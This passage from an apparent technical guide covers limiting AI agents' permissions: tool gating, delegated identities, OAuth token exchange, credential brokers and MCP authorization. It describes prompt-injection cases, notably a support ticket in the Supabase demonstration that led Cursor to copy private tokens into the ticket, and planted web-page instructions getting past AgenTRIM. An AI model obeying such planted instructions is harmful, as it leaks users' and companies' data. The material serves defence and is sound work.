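3. If all are high-risk, the agent gets only those tools, and a second language model approves or rejects each call.
4. If the proposal mixes the two kinds, only the low-risk tools are available, and the high-risk calls must wait for a later step.

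The agent's proposal determines which high-risk tool becomes available, so an injected instruction can make the agent propose a bank transfer, which the second model has to catch. To make this check harder to manipulate, the second model receives only a summary of the task's progress, not the agent's reasoning. But the summary draws on tool results, which may contain an attacker's text.

Betser and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 24.3 to 2.3 percent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 77.1 percent of tasks, up from 71.1 percent. However, tasks took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much.

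Most of the attacks that still succeeded used a web-reading tool that the agent was permitted to use. In these attacks, a user asks the agent to summarize a web page for a Slack channel, and the agent encounters an injected instruction to visit another site. AgenTRIM labels the web tool low-risk because it only reads, so nothing checks the call, and the attack works about half the time. Under the permission table's marks, this tool would count as outward communication. A company can change AgenTRIM's labels to match, but labeling everything high-risk made the agent much less useful.

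Risk-aware causal gating replaces the second model's judgment with fixed conditions. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe each tool by the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorization it needs. A planner then searches for the best chain of tools from the current facts to the goal. Each chain π gets a score, and the lowest score wins:

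score(π) = Σ cᵢ + λ Σ riskᵢ

Here cᵢ is the amount that tool i adds to a chain's score before risk is counted, which is 1 in the experiments. The risk value is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk one and 4 for a high-risk one, and the operator sets λ to control how strongly risk counts. Suppose the agent can reach its goal with one high-risk tool or with four low-risk ones. The safe chain scores 4 whatever λ is, and the lower score is better. If λ is 0.5, the risky chain scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so it is chosen. If λ is 2, the risky chain scores 9, so the safe chain is chosen.

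The system shows the model only the next tools in the winning chain and hides medium- and high-risk tools until the required authorization is present. If authorization is missing, it shows the lowest-risk tool that can obtain it. If no such tool exists, the system requests outside help.

In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The model doesn't see the `send_email` tool until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user only wants a summary of the email, the model never sees `send_email`.

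Iyer and Babu tested seven models on 80 tasks, with three versions of an injected instruction for each. When the planner ignored risk and authorization, each model called the targeted tool in 25 percent of trials. With the full method, no model called it, and the models still completed every task that legitimately required a risky tool. Average token use rose about 17 percent, from 2,101 to 2,456 per task.

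The identical 25 percent comes from how Iyer and Babu built the benchmark. A quarter of the tasks offered a risky shortcut, and every model took it when it was visible. Where possible, the test also forced the model to choose from a very short list, so it could hardly refuse. The result confirms that a model can't call a tool the system withholds, but it gives little information about how often models would misuse the tool in practice. Iyer and Babu wrote all the tasks and attacks and have not yet tested the method on an independent benchmark.

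The method also depends on its settings and on trustworthy authorization. In a simulation with λ at 0.5, the planner kept choosing shortcuts that the authorization check blocked, and half the tasks that needed a risky tool failed. When an attacker could forge the authorization, the attack rate returned to 25 percent. Even genuine authorization doesn't control how the agent uses a tool. Once the agent can see `send_email`, text in Dana's message can still influence what the agent writes.

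Someone also has to describe every tool in this form and translate each request into a precise goal. That may be worthwhile for an assistant with a hundred tools and a few dangerous ones. The reporting assistant has six tools and uses them in much the same order each time, so its host could simply hide `notify_manager` until `save_report` has succeeded.

Hiding `run_sql` leaves the old database login in place, however, so a programming error in `search_complaints` could still expose every customer's record.

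## Identities and credentials for corporate systems

To replace the reporting program's old database login, the company first has to decide whose identity the reporting assistant uses at each system. An identity is the account whose permissions the system checks and whose name it logs. The company then has to issue a credential that allows little beyond the task.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

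The assistant can act as the sales manager, as itself, or as itself on the manager's behalf.

To act as the manager, the assistant signs in with the manager's password or presents a token that names only the manager. *RFC 8693*, the internet standard for exchanging one token for another, calls this impersonation. The assistant then has all of the manager's rights, within any limits the token sets, and the receiving system cannot tell the two apart. A password sets no such limits, so the assistant gets every permission the manager has collected over the years. If the manager once worked in finance, they may still have access to the payroll folder because nobody removed it. The manager may never open that folder again, but a planted instruction could make the assistant open it within seconds, and the log would show the manager opening it. The company would also have to change the manager's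 password to shut the assistant out.

An assistant with its own account leaves a clearer log, and the company can disable the account without disrupting anyone's own work. But everyone who uses the assistant can act with its permissions, which brings back the confused deputy problem. For example, a manager whose own access is limited to European customers can get American customers' complaints by asking the assistant.

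When the assistant acts on the manager's behalf, its credential names both of them. The receiving system can then check both sets of permissions and log both names.

| The agent acts as | What it can reach | What the log shows | How to cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Everything the user can, unless the token is narrower | Only the user | End the user's sessions or change the password |
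| Itself | Whatever its own account permits, for every user | Only the agent | Disable the agent's account |
| Itself, on the user's behalf | Only what both may reach, if the system checks both | The agent and the user | Disable the agent, or withdraw one user's consent |

In October guidance for Foundry, its platform for building agents, Microsoft distinguishes whether an agent may use a tool from whether the resulting call may reach a particular user's data. It recommends a delegated user identity when the data depends on who is asking, and a dedicated agent identity for unattended work. Agents may share an identity during development if they need the same temporary permissions. No agent in production should run on a human developer's credential.

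If the complaints report ran automatically every Monday at six, no manager would be signed in to delegate access to the assistant. The assistant would need its own account with narrow permissions. The database could no longer check the recipient's permissions, so the company would have to control who receives the report.

Many companies never settle the question. Microsoft describes investigations that stall because the logs record which tool an agent called but not who authorized the call or under what role.

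### Token exchange step by step

Token exchange is the usual way to obtain a credential that names both parties. For the complaints report, it could work like this:

1. The manager signs in to the host application. The authorization server, which is the company's service for issuing tokens, gives the application a token for the manager. A `may_act` field in the token can name the assistant as a program allowed to act for the manager.
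2. The application asks the authorization server for a new token. It sends the manager's token as the "subject token", the assistant's token as the "actor token", the name of the service it wants to call and the scopes it needs. It also proves its own identity.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens, checks that the assistant may act for the manager, and applies the company's policy for that service.
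4. If the policy allows the request, the server issues a new token.
5. The application presents the new token to the customer-records server, which checks it on every call.

Decoded, the new token could contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "customer-records",
  "sub": "sales-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "report-assistant" },
  "scope": "complaints:read",
  "nbf": 1791193500,
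  "exp": 1791194400
}
```

The `sub` field names the person whose rights are in use, and `act` names the program using them. The `aud` field (for "audience") names the only service that should accept the token. The last two fields give the times when the token becomes valid and when it expires, in seconds since 1970. They are 900 seconds apart, so the token works for 15 minutes.

The call should succeed only if it falls within all three sets of limits:

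allowed = manager's rights ∩ assistant's rights ∩ token's scopes

The manager has access to payroll and may read anything about European customers. The assistant may read complaints and three contact fields for any customer. The token covers only complaints. The assistant can read only what all three allow, which is European customers' complaints.

This intersection is not automatic, because Jones and colleagues define the messages and fields but leave the policy to each company. The authorization server can compare scopes, but it usually has no list of which customers are European, so the customer-records server has to check each customer's region. If it checks only the scope, nothing enforces the manager's regional limit.

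The actor token is also optional, and without it the new token names only the manager, which is impersonation again. A product's name doesn't reliably show whether it uses impersonation. For example, Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes an "on-behalf-of" flow that uses "agent-specific impersonation". Decoding a test token and checking the log entry it produces is safer than relying on the name.

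A single token for several services can grant more permission than an application needs, because every scope in the token applies at every service. For example, an application might need to write a draft to the file server but only read the customer database. If it requests one token with `read` and `write` scopes for both, it can also write to the database. A separate token for each service avoids this. It also limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, since the file server should reject a token whose audience is the customer database.

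Cancelling the manager's original token does not necessarily cancel the tokens already exchanged for it. The standard creates no lasting link between them, so whether a cancellation carries over depends on the implementation. If the exchanged tokens last 15 minutes, the assistant loses access soon after the authorization server stops issuing new ones, but if they last a day, it could keep working until the next morning.

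### Setting limits at different layers

Permissions that should hold for years and permissions for a single report don't belong in the same place. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* separates the identities involved in a call and assigns a kind of limit to each. If the wholesale company ran its assistant on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, the division could look like this:

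| Layer | What it identifies | Limit that belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | The role the agent's program runs under | The broadest set of actions it may ever take | Can read customer data and save drafts, but cannot delete records or change permissions |
| Transaction | One run or one call | Limits for this operation | Ten named customers, third quarter, 15 minutes |
| User | The person who asked | Limits that depend on that person | European customers only |

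At the service layer, AWS recommends a permission boundary, which limits a role's permissions even if someone later attaches a broader policy. This matters most for an agent that can edit policies, which could otherwise widen its own access. At the transaction layer, the program requests temporary credentials with a session policy, which lists permissions for that session alone. The session gets only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow, so an error in the session policy cannot grant more than the role allows. AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes.

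At the user layer, by contrast, the system that holds the data checks the user's permissions. AWS's gateway for agent tools runs under one role, which has to cover everything its connected tools need. If the gateway passes on the user's identity, each system behind it can block access to data that user may not see, even when the gateway's role would allow it.

Conditions can also restrict where and when a credential works, for example by allowing its use only from the company's own network. They make a stolen credential less useful without reducing the permissions of an agent that meets them.

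AWS suggests generating policies from logs of the access an agent has used. This is a good way to find unneeded permissions. But if an agent has been reading more than it should, the generated policy will let it continue, so the company should compare that policy with its permission table. AWS also warns against widening a role whenever a call fails, since the refusal may be correct.

### Microsoft's agent identities

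Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, now has a separate type of account for agents. According to Microsoft's *What are agent identities*, such an account can use rights that an administrator gives it directly or rights that a user has delegated to it. Entra also blocks agents from getting a set of high-risk permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's Microsoft 365 data, according to Microsoft's documentation on agent permissions.

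In Entra Agent ID, each agent identity belongs to a "blueprint". The blueprint holds the credentials, while the agent identities hold the permissions, according to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026). Someone who steals the blueprint's credentials may therefore be able to act as every agent made from it. If a company creates its reporting assistant and its payments agent from one blueprint, the two agents depend on the same credentials even though their permissions are separate.

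For any type of account, Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner, a written purpose and roles built around small tasks, such as "create a draft ticket". If several agents share a secret, nobody can tell their actions apart or cut off one without cutting off the rest. The log should record the agent, its role and scope, the resource, the action, the user it acted for, the time and an identifier that links a task's records across systems. Microsoft also advises teams to practice disabling an agent. A disabled account may still have working tokens, and a drill is an easy way to find them.

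Tool binding connects these identities to the approved tools. Microsoft's Foundry guidance describes an agent that reviews invoices. Its only tool uses the agent's own identity to read one approved invoice from one storage container. The agent may make at most 20 reads per run, each no larger than 5 megabytes. According to the guidance, a requirement "is not yet enforceable" if nobody can turn it into a role assignment, a tool's list of arguments or a check at run time.

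In this design, the connection between agent and tool handles authentication, not the prompt or the agent's code. A default option in Microsoft's Python library tries several credentials in turn until one works. That suits a developer's laptop, but in production it could accidentally use a more powerful credential, so Microsoft advises naming the intended type. The account that deploys the agent doesn't need permission to read business data.

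### Keeping keys away from the model

A key in the model's context can end up in a report, a log or an email to an attacker. Static API keys are the worst kind to lose because, as Surapani and colleagues note, the service receiving the key can't distinguish the intended agent from anyone else who has it.

A credential broker lets a model use a service without having access to the credential. The model writes an ordinary tool call with no credential in it. The host sends the call to the broker, which authenticates the program that sent it, finds or requests a token for that one service, adds the token to the request and forwards it. The model receives only the result.

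The agent's program still needs a way to authenticate to the broker. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping this starting identity separate from the authority to act. It should prove which program is running but grant no access by itself, because otherwise the company has only replaced several powerful credentials with one.

A broker keeps an agent from copying a token, but the agent can still misuse the access that the token gives. If the broker will add a token to any request for the customer database, an agent following an injected instruction can read the whole database. The broker or the service therefore has to check whether each call should be allowed. A broker also holds many tokens in one place, which makes it a target.

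A company can also bind each token to the program that requested it. One method is DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), in which the program signs each request with a private key that it never sends. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the signature. But Surapani and colleagues note that the signature doesn't show that the model made the request for an authorized purpose. An agent hijacked by prompt injection would still sign its requests correctly.

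### Handing work to a sub-agent

Agents often pass parts of a job to other agents. The reporting assistant might start a sub-agent for each of the ten customers to summarize that customer's complaints. If each sub-agent uses the assistant's token, which is the easiest setup, a malicious complaint from one customer could make a sub-agent read the other nine customers' complaints or write to the manager's drafts folder.

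Surapani and colleagues call the general problem authority drift, in which permissions become broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than those the user granted. Instructions tend to lose detail at each hand-over. By the time a sub-agent calls a tool, its credential may identify the program but not the manager.

Token exchange can record a hand-over by letting the assistant exchange its token for one that names the sub-agent in `act`, with the assistant nested inside as the previous actor. Jones and colleagues require services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a call, so the nested entry is useful only for tracing the call later. The new token's scope, audience and expiry time, or the sub-agent's own permissions, must limit what the sub-agent can do.

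A scope such as `complaints:read` can't express "Northfield Foods only". Macaroons, a type of token that carries its own restrictions, can. The assistant adds a line such as `customer = Northfield Foods` and calculates a new signature from the old signature and the added line:

new signature = HMAC(old signature, added restriction)

HMAC is a keyed hash, which is practically impossible to reverse. The sub-agent receives only the new signature, so it can add further restrictions but can't recover the old signature to remove one. The customer-records server has the original key and repeats the calculation to check the token. It also needs code to interpret and enforce each restriction. An assistant can restrict a token this way without contacting the authorization server, which is useful when it starts many short-lived sub-agents.

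The rules for hand-overs between companies are less settled. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the current standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors over several exchanges, and proposes six formats that disclose different amounts of the chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that systems are also inconsistent in how they record a single agent acting for a user. Both are drafts. Until the standard is settled, a company that sends work to an outside agent should assume that the outside system may lose the record of which user the work is for, and should hand over a token that could do no harm, whoever used it.

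### A database key that bypassed the row rules

Supabase hosts databases for app developers and supports row-level security, which limits the rows each account can see. In 2025 a team at General Analysis showed how an agent connected through Supabase's MCP server could leak data despite those limits.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes a demonstration in which a developer asks the AI code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through an account called `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security. One ticket, written by an attacker, contains an instruction to read the private `integration_tokens` table and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. Cursor does so, and the attacker reads the tokens in the ticket.

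Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) responds that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. The company objects that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but concedes that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privilege. The row-level security rules were working, but they didn't apply to the account the agent was using.

Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings to make the model ignore such instructions, which reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. A read-only login would have stopped this attack, because the agent couldn't have written the tokens into the ticket. Supabase's server now offers a mode that runs queries as a read-only database user, and Supabase recommends turning it on by default. But the agent could still read the private table in that mode, and might be able to leak the data through another connected tool.

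A login that could read only the support tables would have limited the damage more reliably. Having the agent act as the developer would probably not have helped, because a developer who runs the database can usually read the tokens table too. Restricting an agent to the permissions that both it and its user hold gives little protection unless the agent's own permissions are narrow. Supabase goes further and advises never connecting an agent directly to production data.

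### The theft of Drift's tokens

The theft from Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites, required no prompt injection. Drift's maker, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that connected Drift to those companies' other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the attacker used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organizations (The Hacker News, 2025).

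Cloudflare (2025), which runs network services for websites, published a timeline of its own case. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days studying it. On August 17 the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted secrets into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, three days after the export.

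Restricting the IP addresses from which a token works would have been the most effective control. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attacker tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account too. The attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. Okta sells identity products, but this control was a Salesforce setting. CyberScoop reports that few companies use it because someone has to configure the addresses by hand with help from every vendor. The restriction would not have stopped an attacker who sent the requests from inside Drift's own systems.

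Narrower permissions would have reduced what the attacker could steal with each token. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. That job may require creating a support case, but probably not exporting all the old ones. Narrow permissions did limit the harm from the email tokens taken in the same theft. Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker could reach only the few Google Workspace accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift.

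Short-lived access tokens would probably have made less difference, because the attacker also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. DPoP could have blocked the stolen tokens, but only if Salesloft had kept the private keys somewhere the attacker couldn't reach.

OAuth did make the cleanup easier. Salesloft could invalidate all the affected OAuth tokens by replacing its own client keys, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the service that issued it.

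### Credentials for the reporting assistant

The wholesale company can now choose an identity for each system the reporting assistant uses. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) examines a similar agent whose identity depends on which of its four MCP servers it is using. The agent reads company documents with the employee's authority but queries a fixed set of database tables under its own identity. The reporting assistant needs a similar mix of identities.

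| System | The assistant acts as | Credential | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company files | Itself, on the manager's behalf | 15-minute token for the file server | Payroll and every other file not shared with the assistant |
| Customer records | Itself, on the manager's behalf | 15-minute token for the customer-records server | Customers the manager may not see; all changes to records |
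| Company chat | Itself | Broker-held token that can message only the manager | Other employees and channels |
| Email | – | None | All email |

The company gives the assistant's account access to the revenue file, the report template and the manager's drafts folder. The file server opens a file only if both the manager and the assistant have permission to use it. If the server can't check two identities, the assistant can use its own account alone. That is nearly as safe if only the manager can run the assistant, because the manager can already open all of these items.

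The customer-records server needs the manager's identity because the records it should return depend on who is asking. The server checks the token, then queries the database through a new login that can read only complaints and the three permitted contact fields. The database also applies row-level rules based on the manager's region. Even if `search_complaints` has a bug, the new login can't change an address, and the row-level rules hide American customers. The company should make sure that the login, unlike Supabase's `service_role`, is subject to those rules.

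If some of the ten largest customers are American, the assistant has to leave them out, and the report should list the omissions so that the manager doesn't think it is complete. If the manager needs those customers' complaints, the company should give the manager access to them instead of giving the assistant a broader login.

The complaints report requires no email, so the assistant gets no email credential. If the manager later asks it to answer the complaints, the company can copy Stevens's arrangement, in which the agent only proposes a message and the employee approves it. The application's backend then gets a mail token from that employee's sign-in and sends the message. The agent never holds the token, and the mail server can record who approved the message.

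Stevens points out that someone who takes over the backend, or registers an extra credential for it, can impersonate employees who have used the system recently. The company should therefore restrict who can change the backend at least as strictly as it restricts the assistant.

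## How the Model Context Protocol handles permissions

The Model Context Protocol has its own rules for how the reporting assistant gets a token for an MCP server, how the server checks it, and how the assistant can request a token with broader scopes. But each server's developer decides what a scope permits, so two servers can follow the same rules and offer very different protection.

The current version of MCP is dated July 28, 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls it the fifth release and reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets March 30, 2027 as the target date for the next version.

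The first version of MCP required no authentication, because the protocol began as a way to connect programs on one computer. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the rules up to November 2025, and the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the latest changes.

| Version | Main changes to permissions |
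|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication |
| March 2025 | OAuth for servers reached over HTTP; tool annotations |
| June 2025 | Servers must check that a token was issued for them |
| November 2025 | Clients can ask for further scopes when a call needs them |
| July 2026 | Clients keep earlier scopes when they ask for more; stricter checks on who issued a reply; roots deprecated |

### Local and remote servers

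Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The specification recommends that servers reached over HTTP follow its OAuth rules, but a server without any login still conforms.

The protocol's authorization rules don't cover a local server that exchanges messages with its client through standard input and output. It should take its credentials from its environment, usually from variables set when the program starts. If a developer puts a classic GitHub token there for the coding agent, the protocol doesn't narrow the token's permissions.

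A local server runs with the same privileges as the client that started it, so it can often read every file the developer can. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends running local servers in a sandbox. It also requires any client with one-click installation to show the user the full command before running it. The operating system and the server's credentials have to limit what a local server can access.

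### One exchange, message by message

Suppose the reporting assistant reaches the company's files through a remote MCP server and doesn't have a token yet. The client sends its first request without one, and the server refuses it. Apart from the web address, this reply is the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://files.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
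                         scope="files:read"
```

The reply names the scope that the request needs and the address of a document about the server. The client then gets a token as follows:

1. It fetches the document, which names the authorization server for this MCP server. It then looks up that authorization server's addresses for signing in and issuing tokens.
2. It identifies itself, preferably with a web address where its developer has published its name and return addresses. The company can also register the client in advance.
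3. It opens the sales manager's browser at the sign-in page. The request includes the scope `files:read`, the MCP server's address in a `resource` field, and a hash of a random secret that the client has just generated.
4. The manager signs in and agrees. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a single-use code.
5. The client sends the code, the secret and the `resource` field to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token for that MCP server.
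6. The client repeats its original request with the token, which it must also include in every later request.

The secret stops a thief who intercepts the code from exchanging it for a token. It doesn't help if an attacker runs one of the authorization servers that the client uses and tricks the client into sending that server a code issued by another, because the client would send the secret too. The July version therefore requires the client to compare the issuer named in the reply at step 4 with the one it chose at the start. However, authorization servers don't yet have to include the issuer in their replies, and the check can't protect replies from servers that never include it.

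The assistant can now read the revenue file. When it tries to save the report, the server refuses again. The main part of this reply is:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:write",
                         error="insufficient_scope"
```

The client responds with step-up authorization, which means asking for a token with broader permissions after a server refuses a call for lack of permission. It requests both `files:read` and `files:write`, the manager consents again, and the client retries the save with the new token. The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced this way of requesting scopes as they are needed.

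Step-up authorization works badly when nobody is there to consent. If the complaints report runs at six on Monday morning under the assistant's own account, the specification lets the client abort the request immediately. The company should grant that account the scopes in the permission table beforehand.

Clients may also lack step-up consent. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user's bug report on the forum for the code editor Cursor, describes a client that showed the insufficient-scope error but offered no way to grant the missing scope without logging out. A developer whose users have such clients has a reason to request every scope at the first login.

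### Why a server must refuse tokens issued for others

An MCP server must reject any token that the authorization server didn't issue for it. Suppose the manager also connects the assistant to an outside travel-booking server. If the file server accepted tokens meant for the booking server, anyone who broke into the booking server could use the manager's booking token to open company files.

The specification also forbids an MCP server from passing a client's token to the service behind it. The server must use a separate credential for the service, such as one from a token exchange. If it passed on the client's token, the service's logs could attribute the call to the wrong program, and a client that could use the token directly with the service could bypass the MCP server's checks.

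The scopes the manager approved don't automatically limit that second credential. A file server might accept a token with only `files:read` while using a login that can delete everything in the company's storage. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement of two linked authorizations in 81 of the 119 servers they tested in depth.

A server that relays requests to an outside service can also become a confused deputy. This can happen when the relay uses a single client ID at the service for everybody who connects through it. After the manager consents once, the service may set a cookie in the manager's browser and skip the consent screen the next time it receives that ID. An attacker can then register a new client with the relay and send the manager a link. When the manager clicks it, the service skips the consent screen and the relay sends an authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges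 it for a token. To prevent this, the specification requires the relay to get the user's consent for each new client before sending them to the outside service.

### How scopes accumulate

A server doesn't have to name a scope in its first refusal. If it doesn't, the specification recommends that the client request every scope in the server's `scopes_supported` list. Suppose the file server lists `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:delete` and `files:share`. An assistant that only has to read one spreadsheet would then ask for permission to delete and share files as well.

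This rule exists because a general-purpose client can't determine which of an unfamiliar server's scopes a task needs. Requesting all of them leaves the decision to the authorization server and the user, and avoids interrupting the user again later. But the sales manager may not understand the scopes either, and the security guidance warns that users decline requests with too many scopes.

The rule does little harm if the list is short. `scopes_supported` is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, and the guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server's developer does this and also leaves the scope out of the first refusal, every client that follows the rules will request far more access than it needs.

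Step-up authorization also adds to what a client holds, because the client should combine its old scopes with the new ones:

next request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes named in the refusal

*MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by Soormally of WunderGraph, shows what happens without this rule. WunderGraph's MCP server requires a different scope for each tool. In a test with the official TypeScript development kit, the client first obtained `employees:read` and looked up some employees. It then tried to update an employee's mood, which required `employees:write`. The kit replaced the old scope with the new one, so the next read failed. The client then requested `employees:read` alone and lost `employees:write`. This cycle repeated endlessly, with the browser reopening for consent each time.

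At the time, the specification called for servers to repeat a client's existing scopes in each refusal, so servers had to keep track of those scopes. Soormally proposed that the server should name only the scopes the current call needs and that the client should add them to the ones it already has. The July version works this way.

Combining old and new scopes particularly suits long tasks. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that agents may keep working long after the user's first request and need more privileges as they learn more. An agent that lost its old permissions whenever it gained a new one would often get stuck.

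The drawback is that the client's authority only grows, because the step-up procedure has no step for giving up a scope that the task no longer needs. After saving the report, the assistant still has `files:write`, and an instruction planted in the next document it reads could cause it to misuse that permission. The formula also includes every scope the client has requested, even if the client never received it. If the manager refuses `files:share` once, a client that follows the formula literally will ask for it again at the next step-up.

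A client can avoid much of this without breaking the rules, because the protocol only recommends combining the scopes. It could keep two tokens and use the one with `files:write` only for saving. It could also discard its tokens after each report and start again with `files:read`. Some researchers have developed this second approach into systems that set permissions for each task.

The specification's advice on minimal scopes is mostly for server developers. They should first give clients a small set of scopes for low-risk reading, name the exact scopes needed when refusing a request, and log every increase in a client's scopes. They should also avoid catch-all scopes such as `full-access` and issue a new version whenever they change what a scope permits.

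The guidance is less clear about how much to add at each step. It recommends including related scopes that clients commonly use together, but lists bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts as a mistake. The developer has to decide which scopes are related. For the file server, listing a folder's contents and reading its files are probably related, while sharing files and writing to them are not.

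### What scopes leave open

A scope names a kind of action, so it usually can't express the limits in a permission table:

- **Arguments.** `files:write` covers the manager's drafts and may cover every other file the manager can change.
- **Amounts.** If the trading agent's token has a scope for placing orders, the scope permits an order for 50 dollars or 5,000, and any number of them.
- **Combinations.** Each server checks its own token. The file server doesn't know whether the assistant can also post to a website.
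- **Purpose.** The token doesn't record that the manager wanted a complaints report.

A server can require different scopes for different arguments. For example, a brokerage's server could require a special scope for orders above 500 dollars. But once the trading agent had that scope, it could place any number of large orders until the token expired. The security guidance therefore warns against relying on a token's scopes without additional checks by the server.

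Scopes also can't show whether the person who granted them is still present. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), an article by a company that sells sign-in software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a scope its user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid, and MCP gives the server no standard way to ask for a more recent sign-in. An internet standard called step-up authentication (RFC 9470) does this, but MCP hasn't adopted it. The similarly named step-up authorization would make matters worse, since it would give an unattended agent more permissions. WorkOS recommends a separate approval for such calls, tied to the user and the exact arguments.

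A company can add its own checks at a gateway between its clients and servers. The latest version of the protocol makes this easier because every HTTP request that calls a tool must name the tool in a header, and servers reject requests whose headers don't match their contents (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can therefore block `delete_file` without reading the rest of the message. To restrict a tool's arguments, the gateway has to read the message or use a new option that copies chosen arguments into headers. Several research systems go further and check every call against detailed rules.

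### Tool annotations

Tool annotations are labels that a server can attach to a tool to describe its behavior. A March article from the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four that bear on risk:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
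| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems | True |

The assumptions are cautious, so a client should treat an unlabeled tool as dangerous. Clients vary in how strictly they do this. They most often use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. For example, a client might run a read-only tool immediately but ask before running a destructive one.

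A server can falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a client that relied on the label would skip the confirmation. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025) therefore requires clients to treat these labels, called annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When developers first discussed the feature, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, questioned how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. They settled on calling the labels hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

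A tool accurately labelled as read-only can still leak data if it fetches web pages, because the addresses it requests can contain that data. A client would therefore have to check `openWorldHint` as well and consider which other tools the agent has.

GitHub and OpenAI are working on a proposal for labels that describe trust and sensitivity. These labels could help a client detect that a session has read private data and then tighten its approvals, but they would still be hints. The wholesale company runs its own servers, so it can reasonably use their annotations to decide when to ask the manager. It still has to rely on the narrow database login for firm limits.

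### Roots

Roots are the folders a client lists to show a server where the server should work. A coding agent's client might list only the folder that contains the failing build. The list is guidance, so a local server that ignored it could open any other file its process had access to.

The July version deprecated roots. They still work, and will keep working in every version published within a year of that release, including the one planned for March. Removing them will require a separate decision. The suggested replacements are tool arguments, resource addresses and server configuration.

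Of these replacements, having the developer set the folder in the server's configuration is safer than passing it as a tool argument, because the model chooses tool arguments and a planted instruction can change them. The model can't change the configured folder through a tool call, provided the agent can't edit the configuration file. But this protection depends on the server enforcing the setting, so the coding agent also needs a sandbox that blocks other folders.

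### Enterprise-managed authorization

Under the standard rules, each employee has to approve each server separately. This takes time, and the company's security team can't enforce a consistent policy. An employee might connect a personal account to a work tool.

*Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an optional extension, stable since June, that moves the decision about access to the company's identity provider, the service that signs its employees in. An administrator decides which groups and roles may use each server. When the sales manager signs in, the client gets a signed statement of the manager's identity from the identity provider and exchanges it for an access token from the MCP server's authorization server. The manager never sees a consent screen for that server.

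Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic has added it to Claude, and Microsoft has added it to Visual Studio Code. Companies whose servers accept it include Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Supabase.

The extension helps a company keep employees off servers they shouldn't use, and it records access decisions in one log. It does less to fit permissions to a task, because a manager's role stays the same whether the task is a complaints report or a price list. At the first login, it also connects every server the administrator has enabled. Unless the host hides some of them, an agent may start with more tools than if the manager had connected servers one at a time. The manager no longer sees a consent screen where they might notice an unnecessary scope, so the administrator has to check the scopes beforehand.

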